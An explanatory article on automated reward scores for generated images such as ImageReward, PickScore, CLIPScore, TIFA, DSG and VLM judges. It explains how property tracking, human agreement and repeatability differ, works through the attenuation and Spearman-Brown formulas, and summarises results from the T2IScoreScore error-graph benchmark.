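# Are automated reward scores for generated images valid but unreliable, and how can one tell?

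## What reward scores are and the two claims made for them

Text-to-image generators make pictures from written prompts. Asking people to judge the pictures is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, so researchers who build or compare generators leave much of the grading to another model, called a reward model. It takes an image, usually with its prompt, and returns a single number, the reward score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the score as s = R(I, p), where I is the image and p is the prompt. Some reward models don't use the prompt. For example, the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small linear model, rates only how attractive an image is.

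Abdel Magid and colleagues list the ways developers use reward scores. Developers filter training datasets with them and grade a generator by its average score over many prompts. They also generate a batch of images for one prompt and keep the one with the highest score, and they adjust a generator's weights, or the random noise from which an image starts, to raise the score. These uses have different requirements. Picking the best of a batch requires only that the scores rank images for the same prompt correctly. Grading a generator requires scores that can be meaningfully averaged across prompts. Training requires scores that remain accurate on images unlike any that existed when the reward model's developers collected their data.

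### Preference models and the Bradley-Terry rule

A preference model is a reward model that learns from choices people have made between images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) present ImageReward as the first general-purpose model of this kind. They chose 10,000 varied prompts, with 4 to 9 images each, from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts typed by real users. This gave them 177,304 candidate pairs. Annotators from a commercial labelling firm sorted the prompts and flagged the problematic ones. They rated each image on its alignment with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt by preference, following written guidance on handling conflicts between the criteria. Inspectors double-checked every annotation. After two months, Xu and colleagues had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 compared pairs.

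The dataset has about 15 pairs per prompt. One annotator who ranks nine images produces up to 36 pairs in a single sitting, so the dataset contains considerably fewer independent judgments than pairs.

To turn rankings into scores, Xu and colleagues trained a network to give the preferred image of each pair the higher number. The rule underneath is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each image i a score r_i and sets

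P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring image's chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r_i − r_j) over all the pairs in which people preferred image i to image j. This loss is largest when the network scores the rejected image far above the preferred one.

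PickScore, another widely used preference model, uses effectively the same rule. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which users typed their own prompts, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The training objective compares these choices with e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)), and dividing top and bottom by e^(s₁) gives σ(s₁ − s₂). For a tie, the target is 0.5 for each image, which pulls the two scores together.

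The rule uses only the difference between two scores. Adding any constant c to every score for one prompt therefore has no effect, since (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j. A preference model could score every image for a castle prompt five points higher and every image for a fruit bowl prompt five points lower, and it would fit the training pairs equally well. In practice one set of weights serves all prompts, which probably keeps such offsets modest, but the objective does not limit them. A score of 1.2 on one prompt and 0.4 on another is thus weak evidence that the first image is better. Comparing two generators on the same prompts is safer, because the offsets cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

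The rule also doesn't capture why people preferred an image, and the instructions given to annotators can strongly affect this. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, annotators for the data behind HPS, a third well-known preference model, ranked images on prompt match and image quality, with quality taking precedence. Current practice uses more votes but follows the same principle. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare images from more than 100 generators. They write that the model captures visual quality, composition and aesthetics but "does not explicitly monitor the prompt adherence", and they added a separate score for that.

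### Alignment metrics and VLM judges

An alignment metric measures only how well an image matches its prompt. CLIPScore is the simplest one in wide use. It relies on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million captioned web images to turn pictures and texts into vectors, with matching pairs pointing in similar directions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the score as 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0), where c is the text vector and v is the image vector. The factor of 2.5 only rescales the score to be closer to a 0 to 1 range, since the cosines they observed ran from roughly 0 to 0.4. They built the metric to grade captions written for photographs, but people who grade image generators hold the text fixed and vary the image.

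A single vector can only coarsely summarize a whole sentence. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* that CLIP's text encoder tends to confuse a horse eating grass with grass eating a horse. What counts as a high score also depends on the image's style. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is low for a realistic image and high for pixel art, so style differences distort comparisons in much the same way as the prompt offsets above.

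Question-based metrics break the prompt into parts. In *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes questions with known answers from the prompt, and a visual question answering model answers them from the image. For "A photo of three dogs", the questions include "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", the latter with the choices 1 to 4. Hu and colleagues drop any question that a separate text-only model, given the prompt, answers differently. The score is the share of correct answers. Their benchmark averages 6.3 questions per prompt, so a typical image can get only about seven distinct scores, and one misread question changes its score by about a sixth of the scale.

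Cho and colleagues found a further weakness in this approach. A visual question answering model may answer that a picture has no motorcycle in it, and then answer that the motorcycle is blue. Their Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) splits the prompt into the smallest facts that can be checked and records which facts depend on which. If the answer about the motorcycle is no, DSG skips the question about its colour. VQAScore, by Lin and colleagues, doesn't split the prompt. It inserts the whole prompt into one question, "Does this figure show '…'?", and uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score. This score is continuous but doesn't identify what is wrong with the image.

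VLM judges are general vision-language models with written instructions to rate or compare images. A typical instruction, reproduced in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), is to act as an impartial judge, compare a generated image with a reference image made from the same prompt, explain the judgement briefly and finish with a score from 1 to 5. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) notes that one can ask such a model separately about style, artifacts or the presence of objects, whereas PickScore, ImageReward and similar scorers give only an overall judgement. But what a VLM judge's score measures depends on how the instruction is worded. The instruction above combines content, accuracy, visual quality and faithfulness in a single number, so a reader who sees a 3 cannot tell which of them lowered the score.

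These families overlap. For example, Ban and colleagues added a faithfulness score to their preference model. The score uses a DSG-style checklist of yes/no questions, 182,000 for 10,000 prompts, which a VLM judge answers. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) therefore classify reward models both by how they are built and by what they are for. Classification by purpose matters more here, because a score can only be right or wrong relative to a purpose.

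### Property tracking and human agreement

People who publish or use a reward score usually make two claims for it. The first, property tracking, is that the score changes when its target property changes and stays the same when only other things change. The target property is the quality the score is supposed to measure in a given use, and the claim is meaningless until someone names it. The second, human agreement, is that the score orders or rates images as people do.

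Hessel and colleagues tested both claims for CLIPScore in separate experiments. In one, they correlated it with human ratings of captions. In the other, they took 32,000 photographs, each with a true caption and a copy in which someone had swapped one noun phrase for a wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher 87.2% of the time. This second test doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence should matter more. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, argue that ratings collected across different prompts are subjective and tend to mix in judgements of quality and style, so they test whether a metric ranks images for one prompt by their objective error count. Lin and colleagues consider the ideal alignment score to be one that closely matches human judgement.

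When the target property is human preference itself, the two claims are nearly the same, and the remaining question is whose preference counts. The claims differ when the target is something like prompt match, as a small invented example shows.

Take the prompt "three red apples on a blue plate" and count errors. A picture with no errors shows exactly that. In a picture with one error there are only two apples; with two errors, the two apples are also green; with three, the plate is white as well. Now make each picture twice, once handsome, with good light and composition, and once dull. That gives eight pictures. Two scores grade them. The error counter goes by the number of errors and ignores looks, while the beauty score goes by looks and ignores errors. Two panels of people grade them as well. The matchers answer the question "which picture fits the prompt better?" and decide by errors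 alone. The likers answer "which picture do you like better?" and decide by looks alone. With prompt match as the target property, all four combinations turn up:

| | Against the matchers | Against the likers |
|---|---|---|
| Error counter | tracks the property, agrees with people | tracks the property, does not agree with people |
| Beauty score | does neither | agrees with people, does not track the property |

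In the top right corner of the table, the error counter is no better than chance at predicting which picture the likers prefer. They have a preference in 16 of the 28 possible pairs, those that set a handsome picture against a dull one. In 4 of the 16, both pictures have the same number of errors, so the error counter returns a tie. In the other 12, it agrees with the likers six times and disagrees six times. Yet it makes no mistakes as a measure of prompt match. The score stays the same along each row of the table, while the people and the question they were asked change.

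Real people, unlike either panel, consider both looks and errors. Suppose they go by looks first and use errors only to break ties. The error counter then agrees with them in 18 of the 24 pairs it can decide, or 75%, even though they choose by looks whenever the two conflict. A score can therefore agree with people fairly often while mostly measuring something other than what they care about most.

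The choice of pictures can also mislead. If a test set contains only attractive pictures with zero or one error and dull pictures with two or three, then whenever two pictures differ in beauty score, the one with the higher score has fewer errors. The beauty score therefore looks like a decent measure of prompt match. Real test sets may well lean this way, since a stronger generator is likely to make pictures that are both prettier and more accurate.

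### What "reliable" means

Reliability is a third property of a score, and the word causes a good deal of confusion. Measurement theory, which grew up around educational and psychological tests, splits the error in a score into two parts. Random error, or noise, varies from one measurement to the next and averages out over many of them. Systematic error, or bias, stays in the same direction however often one measures. Reliability is the absence of noise, while bias reduces validity. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this scheme to automatic metrics for text, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the same division for language models used as judges.

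A score is reliable in this sense if it repeats. A deterministic metric such as CLIPScore returns the same number for the same image file every time, while a VLM judge that samples its answers may give the two-apple picture a 4 in one run and a 3 in the next. Xiao and colleagues also count the choice of test items as a source of noise. A score that repeats perfectly on each image can still give a generator a noisy average if the average rests on few prompts. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use together with AI, warns that a measure can be reliable without being valid. The beauty score is an example when someone uses it to measure prompt match.

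In this scheme, agreement with human judges is one kind of evidence for validity. Xiao and colleagues call it concurrent validity, while *AutoMetrics* (2025) calls it criterion validity and lists it alongside content validity and construct validity. It is evidence only if the human ratings are themselves a sound measure of the target. When the target is prompt match, the matchers' choices meet that condition and the likers' choices do not.

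Much writing on generated images instead uses "reliability" to mean agreement with human judgments. *KnowVis* (2026) tests "judge reliability" by comparing a model's verdicts on 480 images with human labels, and *ImagenWorld* (2026) assesses the reliability of automatic evaluation by comparing VLM ratings with human ones. Kirstain and colleagues recommend PickScore as the "more reliable" metric because it correlates better with the rankings of real users. Other papers use the word in other senses. Hu and colleagues call CLIPScore unreliable because CLIP cannot count objects or reason about how they combine, which is a complaint about how well the score tracks the property it is meant to measure. In the subtitle of Cho and colleagues' paper, "reliability" refers to well-formed questions and consistent answers.

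Some papers use "reliability" in several senses on the same page. *Blending Concepts* (2026) checks, under the heading of evaluator reliability, whether a second judge model ranks the generators as the first one did, and then whether the judges match five trained annotators on 200 images. Two judge models with the same bias would easily pass the ranking check. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tests the reliability of its score against the average rating of 12 participants on 30 images, and in the same paragraph reports the "internal reliability" of those participants, meaning how well they agreed.

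The question whether image scores are "valid but unreliable" uses "unreliable" in a sense common in image evaluation. It asks whether a score tracks a property but doesn't agree well with human judgments, as when a score counts the errors in images correctly but doesn't match which images people like. In measurement theory, the same phrase would describe an error counter that makes random mistakes but is right on average. Scoring more images would help with the random mistakes but not with the lack of human agreement, because counting errors is different from judging how much one likes an image. *Property tracking*, *human agreement* and *repeatability* are therefore safer terms, with "repeatability" for what measurement theory calls reliability.

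## Whether a score can be valid and unreliable at once

A score can be valid and unreliable at once, within limits that depend on whether "unreliable" means that the score varies when the measurement is repeated or that it doesn't match people's judgments. Splitting a score into parts helps show where those limits are.

### True property, bias and noise

Write the score of one image as

x = t + b + e

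where t is the target property of the image, in the score's own units, b is the bias and e is the noise. Suppose the picture with two apples deserves a 3 out of 5 for prompt match. A VLM judge grades it over and over, and returns a 3 half the time and a 4 half the time. The runs average 3.5, so b is 0.5. In a run that returns a 4, e is another +0.5, and in a run that returns a 3 it is −0.5. Rerunning the judge cannot reveal the bias, which is the same in every run. Someone has to know from another source that the picture deserved a 3.

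*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates the same distinction with a person's height. Ruler readings vary because of the ruler's angle, its coarse marks and human error, but their average converges on the true height if the ruler has no bias. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging ten thousand profiles would therefore give a very precise but too large estimate of the height gap between men and women. If everyone added exactly two centimetres, the estimate would be correct, because equal biases cancel in subtraction. Similarly, a judge that adds half a point only to handsome pictures distorts a ranking, whereas adding half a point to every picture would leave it unchanged.

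Rerunning a score does show how much of it is noise. Let s = t + b stand for the part that stays put. Two runs on the same images give s + e₁ and s + e₂. If the noise in one run is unrelated to the noise in the other, the runs have only s in common, and their correlation across images is

repeatability = var(s) / var(x) = 1 − var(e) / var(x)

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. Xiao and colleagues use this correlation as their test of a metric's stability. They write the model with two parts, as psychometricians usually do: an observed score is a "true score" plus an error that fluctuates around zero. The name is a little unfortunate. Whatever does not average out ends up in the "true score", so in practice it includes the bias.

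A score can thus repeat well and still be a poor measure. Suppose that, across a set of images, 20% of the variance in a judge's scores comes from prompt match, 60% from looks and 20% from noise, and that looks and prompt match are unrelated. The scores' repeatability is 0.8, but their correlation with prompt match is only √0.2, or about 0.45. Averaging ten runs per image cuts the noise variance to a tenth but raises the correlation only to 0.49, and no number of runs can raise it above 0.5.

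### How noise limits an observed correlation

Noise also lowers the correlation between a score and human ratings. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in the early twentieth century, and he later credited the statistician Udny Yule with a simpler proof (Spearman, 1910). The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the result in a few lines.

Let the human rating of an image be y = h + f. Here h is the value the ratings would average to if the same procedure ran endlessly, and f is noise. Assume that e and f are unrelated to each other and to s and h. The covariance of the score and the rating, which measures how far they move together, is then

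cov(x, y) = cov(s, h) + cov(s, f) + cov(e, h) + cov(e, f) = cov(s, h)

since the last three terms of the sum are zero. So noise adds nothing to the covariance. It does widen the spread of both x and y, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The ratio of the standard deviation of s to that of x is the square root of the score's repeatability, and the same goes for h and y. Therefore

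corr(x, y) = corr(s, h) × √(repeatability of x × repeatability of y)

No correlation exceeds 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root on the right. Psychometricians call this reduction in the correlation attenuation. The correction for attenuation undoes it by dividing the observed correlation by the square root.

If a score has a repeatability of 0.5 and human ratings have a repeatability of 0.6, the ceiling on their correlation is √(0.5 × 0.6), or about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.44 then implies a correlation of 0.44 / 0.55, or about 0.80, between the error-free quantities s and h. Comparing 0.44 with 1 instead of 0.55 makes the score look much worse than it is.

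A deterministic score such as CLIPScore has a repeatability of 1 on the same image file, so the ceiling is √0.6, or about 0.77. The same observed correlation of 0.44 then corrects to only 0.57.

Rating more images makes the estimate of the observed correlation more precise, but its expected value stays near 0.44 unless the individual scores or ratings become less noisy. The textbook includes the same warning.

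The correction is reliable only if the errors are independent. Spearman reports that his critics came to accept the formula for truly accidental errors, but doubted that errors in psychology are of that kind. A person taking a test for the second time has had practice, or is tired, and the second test may not measure quite the same thing as the first. People who rate the same image twice may remember their earlier answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The estimate of their repeatability is then too high and the corrected correlation too low.

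Errors that the score and the raters share have the opposite effect. For example, if raters can see the score while they work, cov(e, f) is no longer zero, and the formula counts the shared error as real agreement. Sometimes this produces an impossible correlation. With repeatabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.60 gives a corrected value of 1.10, so either the errors are related, the repeatabilities are too low, or the sample is too small. Often, though, the corrected value stays below 1 and the shared error goes unnoticed.

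Real data can depart from the simple model in other ways. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites work by Elangovan and colleagues on language models as judges, in which high uncertainty among human labellers could make the correlation with their labels look artificially high. The formula alone predicts a lower correlation.

### When the score and the raters share a bias

A shared bias is harder to catch than shared noise because it repeats. In the earlier example, the judge's scores were 20% prompt match, 60% looks and 20% noise. If the raters' long-run ratings depend equally on prompt match and looks, and their repeatability is 0.6, the observed correlation is about 0.67. The correction raises it to 0.97, and a researcher who believed that the raters were judging prompt match would conclude that the judge measures it almost perfectly. But even the judge's error-free scores correlate with prompt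 match at only 0.5. Most of the agreement comes from the judge's and raters' shared preference for attractive images.

The algebra correctly estimated corr(s, h), the correlation between two long-run averages, but both averages contain the bias, so it is a mistake to read the result as a correlation with t. Measured against prompt match, the effect of looks is an error that both averages share, so their errors are not independent.

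Psychologists encountered this problem long before image scoring was automated. In 1920, Edward Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. He thought this was unreasonably high and blamed a "halo effect", in which a general impression influences every separate rating. To address this problem, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring at least two traits, each in at least two ways, and examining all the correlations together.

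In one of their examples, from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores on the test, but at 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty.

Noise alone doesn't explain why the courtesy test and the classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. Campbell and Fiske caution that such a value must be read in light of both measures' repeatabilities, and the test's was poor, at 0.28 against 0.82 for the ratings. But correcting for this raises the correlation only to about 0.27. The same correction raises the correlation between the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty, which had repeatabilities of 0.82 and 0.80, from 0.74 to 0.91. The classmates were apparently giving something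 close to one overall verdict when they rated the two traits.

Campbell and Fiske use cases like this to distinguish reliability from validity, and their distinction suits image scores well. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. The two are regions on a continuum. For a VLM judge, a second run of the same model with the same instruction lies at the reliability end. A different VLM judge lies a little further along, but may well have learned from similar data. Human raters are further away again, though the apple example shows that they can have the same preferences as the judge. Pictures made with a known number of errors are further still, because the correct count doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

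Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a new measure with poorly validated ones can create "a false sense of security". Their example is COMPAS, a model used in the US justice system to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It treats arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other models that do the same, and the agreement would hide the weakness they share.

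### What averaging repairs

Averaging k measurements of the same thing leaves var(s) as it was and divides var(e) by k. If each measurement has repeatability r, the average has repeatability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. If five raters each have a reliability of 0.6, their average has a reliability of 5 × 0.6 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or 0.88. With ten raters it is 0.94, so the returns diminish quickly. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for glossy images.

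In the worked case above, using five raters instead of one would raise the observed correlation from 0.44 to about 0.53 without changing the score itself. Two papers may therefore report different correlations for the same score just because different numbers of people rated each image.

Averaging over prompts has a stronger effect, which is why a noisy score can still rank generators. Suppose generators A and B each make one image for every prompt in a test set, and we subtract B's score from A's for each prompt. The differences vary, partly because the score is noisy and partly because A does better on some prompts than on others. Suppose also that A is better than B by an average of 0.1 standard deviations of these differences.

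If the differences follow a normal distribution, A scores higher on a single prompt 54% of the time, barely above chance. The average difference over n independent prompts has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 1,000 prompts that is about 0.032, less than a third of the true gap, so A has the higher average over 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that B's images are glossier and that this wrongly adds 0.15 units to their scores. The expected difference between A and B is then 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, so B scores higher on average. The chances of correctly putting A ahead are as follows.

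| Prompts | Unbiased score | Score with a bias of 0.15 towards B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 48% |
| 100 | 84% | 31% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 6% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | under 0.01% |

A single biased comparison is wrong 52% of the time, but the biased average over 1,000 prompts is wrong about 94% of the time, so in this case more data makes the conclusion more likely to be wrong. A confidence interval won't reveal the bias, because it accounts only for noise. Around a typical biased average at 1,000 prompts, a 95% interval runs from about −0.11 to +0.01 and misses the true gap of 0.1.

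The calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. A thousand prompts made from a hundred templates, ten near-copies each, may give only about as much information as a hundred independent prompts. Only the difference between the biases towards A and B matters, so the 0.15 would cancel if both generators made equally glossy images.

### One noisy reading

The unbiased score in the table is "valid but unreliable" in the sense of measurement theory. It works well for comparing two generators over 1,000 prompts but is nearly useless for choosing between two individual images, so the phrase describes a score in a particular use.

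People disagree about whether an unreliable measure can be valid partly because they define validity differently. Jacobs and Wallach compare reliability to precision and validity to a lack of statistical bias. On that view, noise does not affect validity, although they add that poor reliability makes validity harder to assess. Xiao and colleagues express one kind of validity as a correlation between the metric and a trusted criterion, which noise does lower. A score with a repeatability of 0.5 cannot correlate above √0.5, or 0.71, with anything unrelated to its noise, including a perfect measurement of the property it targets. With a repeatability of 0.1, the limit is 0.32.

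The correlation is the more useful definition for anyone who has to act on a single score. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A statistical model estimated his effectiveness from his students' test results, and he got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Even if the model's errors average out over thousands of teachers, that would not have helped Clifford, or a head teacher deciding whether to keep him. Jacobs and Wallach think the swing points to a possible mismatch between teacher effectiveness and what the model measures.

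Picking the best image from a batch raises a milder form of the same difficulty, because the top score is probably partly luck. If the scores are roughly normal and have a repeatability of 0.5, an image that scores two points above average will on average score only one point above it on a second run. The image is still probably better than average by the judge's standard, but half of its lead was noise. Calling the score valid does not remove that noise. Averaging several runs per image would reduce it, but would not correct other errors in the score.

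### Disagreement with people

A score can be valid but unreliable without any noise of its own if "unreliable" means that it disagrees with people. Suppose people rate how much they like each image, and prompt match accounts for 20% of the variance in their long-run ratings. The rest comes from the images' looks, which are unrelated to prompt match. A metric that measured prompt match exactly would correlate with those long-run ratings at √0.2, or about 0.45. If the collected ratings have a repeatability of 0.6, the observed correlation would be about 0.35. This low correlation wouldn't be a defect in the metric, because raising it would require measuring something other than prompt match.

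But a bad metric might also have a correlation of 0.35, such as one that was meant to measure prompt match but in fact weakly tracks looks. Asking raters to judge prompt match alone helps to tell the two metrics apart. If the raters' repeatability stays at 0.6, the exact metric's correlation rises to 0.77 and the other's falls to zero. Real raters may not ignore looks so completely, given what happened with Thorndike's teachers.

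Researchers can also unintentionally ask a judge a different question from the one the human raters answered. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* traces how three papers on language models as judges used SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries with human ratings. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. One of the later papers gave its judge a different definition and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original definition but told the judge that one star meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third gave no definition at all. A weak correlation with the SummEval ratings might then come from the judge or from the wording, and researchers can't tell which from the correlation alone.

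Anyone whose metric disagrees with people can reply that it measures something else, but if they choose that target afterwards, no result could count against the metric. The defence works only for a target that someone named beforehand, and it needs evidence that doesn't come from the disputed ratings. *AutoMetrics* provides such evidence for text. It reports rank correlation with human labels, and separately reports how often a metric lowers the score of a deliberately worsened text and how little the score changes after a harmless rewording.

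## Testing whether a score tracks its target property

To test a score without relying on anyone's taste, researchers usually change the target property, keep everything else as constant as possible, and measure how the score changes. Hessel and colleagues did this for captions by swapping one noun phrase and keeping the photograph the same. For generated images, it is more useful to keep the prompt and change the image, because people use the scores to compare images made from the same prompt.

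### The procedure

The tester first defines the target property narrowly enough that two people looking at an image would agree on whether it had changed. "Prompt match" will do if the prompt lists things one can check, but "quality" is too vague. This step is harder with preference models. *T-DIG* (2026), a paper on variety in generated images, notes that two of them, ImageReward and HPSv3, mix prompt match with preference. One can still test ImageReward as a measure of prompt match, but a poor result wouldn't show that it measures preference badly.

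Next, the tester makes the images by editing an existing one, generating new ones from altered prompts, or generating many from one prompt and sorting them by what went wrong. The tester needs several images for each prompt, since scores for different prompts may not be comparable. The tester then scores every image against the original prompt and checks whether the scores fall as the property gets worse, whether the scores of better and worse images overlap, and how large the drop is compared with the score's usual spread. The size of the drop matters because a score can rank images correctly by margins so small that a trivial change to an image would reverse the order.

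A test can use labelled errors instead of people's opinions because an image with all the errors of another plus one more matches the prompt less well, however serious anyone thinks each error is. For example, two green apples on a blue plate match "three red apples on a blue plate" less well than two red apples on a blue plate do. But two red apples on a blue plate and three red apples on a white plate have one error each, and the prompt doesn't settle which is worse. An error count treats them as equal. This does no harm if the test compares only images where one has all the other's errors and more, but it is a substantive assumption if the tester compares other images or averages the drop in score over different errors.

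Edits can also change more than the tester intended. If the tester removes one object from the prompt, the generator draws a whole new picture, with different light and composition. Inpainting, which repaints one region of an image, keeps the rest unchanged but may leave visible seams. If the seams always appear with the errors, a score that detects seams will appear to measure prompt match. Using several images per error level will average out accidental differences, but not differences that always occur with the error.

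### Error graphs

Saxon and colleagues built T2IScoreScore, a benchmark that tests scores on images with progressively more errors. It groups images into semantic error graphs, each based on one prompt. Each node in a graph holds images with the same errors, and an arrow leads from it to a node with those errors and at least one more. A walk follows the arrows from the node with no errors. For a prompt about a boy in a green shirt posing with fruit, one node holds images without fruit and another holds images of boys in blue shirts. The benchmark never compares these two nodes because no arrow joins them, but both lead to a node where the fruit is missing and the shirt is blue.

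The benchmark has about 2,800 images in 165 graphs, with 4 to 76 images per graph, and three annotators checked every graph. Saxon and colleagues count 93,000 possible comparisons between images for the same prompt. A single graph with 76 images accounts for 2,850 of these, so the comparisons are far from independent, and the number of graphs is a better guide to how much evidence there is.

The graphs come from three sources. For the Synth subset, Saxon and colleagues removed things from a prompt, such as the teddy bear from "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", and generated images for each reduced prompt. For Nat, they arranged stock photographs that shared objects or people and wrote a prompt to fit one of them. For Real, they generated many images from one prompt and labelled the errors. Real is the closest to practice because its errors were not introduced deliberately.

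The benchmark measures order with Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks. For a graph S,

rank(S) = average over walks W in S of ρ(scores in W, error counts in W)

with the sign turned so that 100% means a perfect order. Separation uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. If F_A(s) is the share of images in node A that score s or less, then

D(A, B) = largest value of |F_A(s) − F_B(s)| over all s

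sep(S) = average of D over neighbouring nodes

D is 1 when the scores of the two nodes don't overlap at all, and 0 when they have the same distribution. The size of the response is

delta(S) = average over neighbouring nodes of (mean score of A − mean score of B) / σ

where B has more errors than A, and σ is the standard deviation of the metric's scores over all images in the benchmark. Dividing by σ puts metrics with different scales on the same footing.

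The eight apple pictures form a graph with a single walk, from zero errors to three, and each node holds one attractive picture and one dull one. In that order, their ranks by errors are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 7.5 and 7.5, with tied pictures sharing an average rank. The error counter ranks them identically, so its ρ is 1. A score that ranks pictures by looks first, and uses errors only to break ties, gives them ranks of 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7, 4 and 8. After the mean rank of 4.5 is subtracted from every rank, the products of the paired deviations add up to 20. The squared deviations add up to 40 for the error ranks and 42 for the score's ranks, so ρ = 20 / √(40 × 42), or about 0.49.

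The table gives all three measures for several invented scores. σ is calculated across the eight pictures, and the scores that break ties are evenly spaced from 1 to 8.

| Score | rank | sep | delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error counter | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Errors first, looks to break ties | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| Error counter that overlooks the missing apple | 95% | 67% | 80% |
| Looks first, errors to break ties | 49% | 50% | 44% |
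| Beauty score | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Error counter with its sign reversed | −100% | 100% | −89% |

A score that cannot distinguish two apples from three still gets 95% for order, so a high rank value can hide a complete failure to detect one kind of error. Separation ignores direction, so the reversed counter gets the highest possible value. The score in the second row loses two points despite ranking no image wrongly, because Spearman's ρ reaches 100% only if the scores tie wherever the error counts tie. Saxon and colleagues acknowledge that this penalises CLIPScore, whose values rarely tie, more than question-based metrics, whose scores come in steps.

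Separation, by contrast, probably favors CLIPScore over question-based metrics. With one image per node, D is 1 whenever the two scores differ, and CLIPScore's nearly always do. The benchmark averages 3.4 images per prompt at each error level. With three images per node, continuous random numbers would average a D of 0.57. Ties lower D, so question-based metrics have a lower baseline.

### What the error graphs found

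Saxon and colleagues tested CLIPScore and ALIGNScore, a version of it built on a different embedding model, against TIFA and DSG with seven answering set-ups each. They also tested metrics that caption the image and compare the caption with the prompt, and VIEScore, which asks a VLM for a rating. These newer metrics had all reported better agreement with people than CLIPScore. A selection of the results, in percent:

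| Metric | rank, all | rank, Synth | rank, Nat | rank, Real | sep, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 75.0 | 58.0 | 69.3 | 90.7 |
| ALIGNScore | 73.9 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 62.6 | 92.8 |
| TIFA with LLaVA-1.5 | 74.5 | 79.2 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 82.5 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 83.6 | 61.6 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| DSG with LLaVA-1.5 | 76.2 | 80.1 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 83.1 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 82.6 | 73.7 | 73.0 | 84.2 |
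| DSG with Fuyu | 29.5 | 35.4 | 20.5 | 14.2 | 63.6 |
| VIEScore with LLaVA-1.5 | 37.8 | 42.5 | 22.4 | 33.2 | 51.8 |

Saxon and colleagues conclude that the newer metrics fail to significantly outperform CLIPScore, particularly on the errors generators make by themselves. The table supports this conclusion for those errors. On Real, only 4 of the 14 TIFA and DSG variants order the images better than CLIPScore, and the best leads by 3.7 points, on a subset of 165 graphs. Elsewhere, the conclusion understates how well the newer metrics perform. Ten of the 14 variants beat CLIPScore on Synth and 12 on Nat, where DSG with GPT-4V leads it by almost 16 points. CLIPScore's lead in separation is large, but some of it is probably the statistical artefact described above.

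CLIPScore has a far clearer advantage in computation. Saxon and colleagues roughly estimate that DSG with GPT-4V needs over a million times as much computation per image, which matters when scoring millions of images during training.

DSG's results also depend heavily on the answering model. Its order on Real ranges from 14.2% with Fuyu, a small open model, to 73.0% with GPT-4V, so a judgment of DSG's validity needs to specify which model answers its questions.

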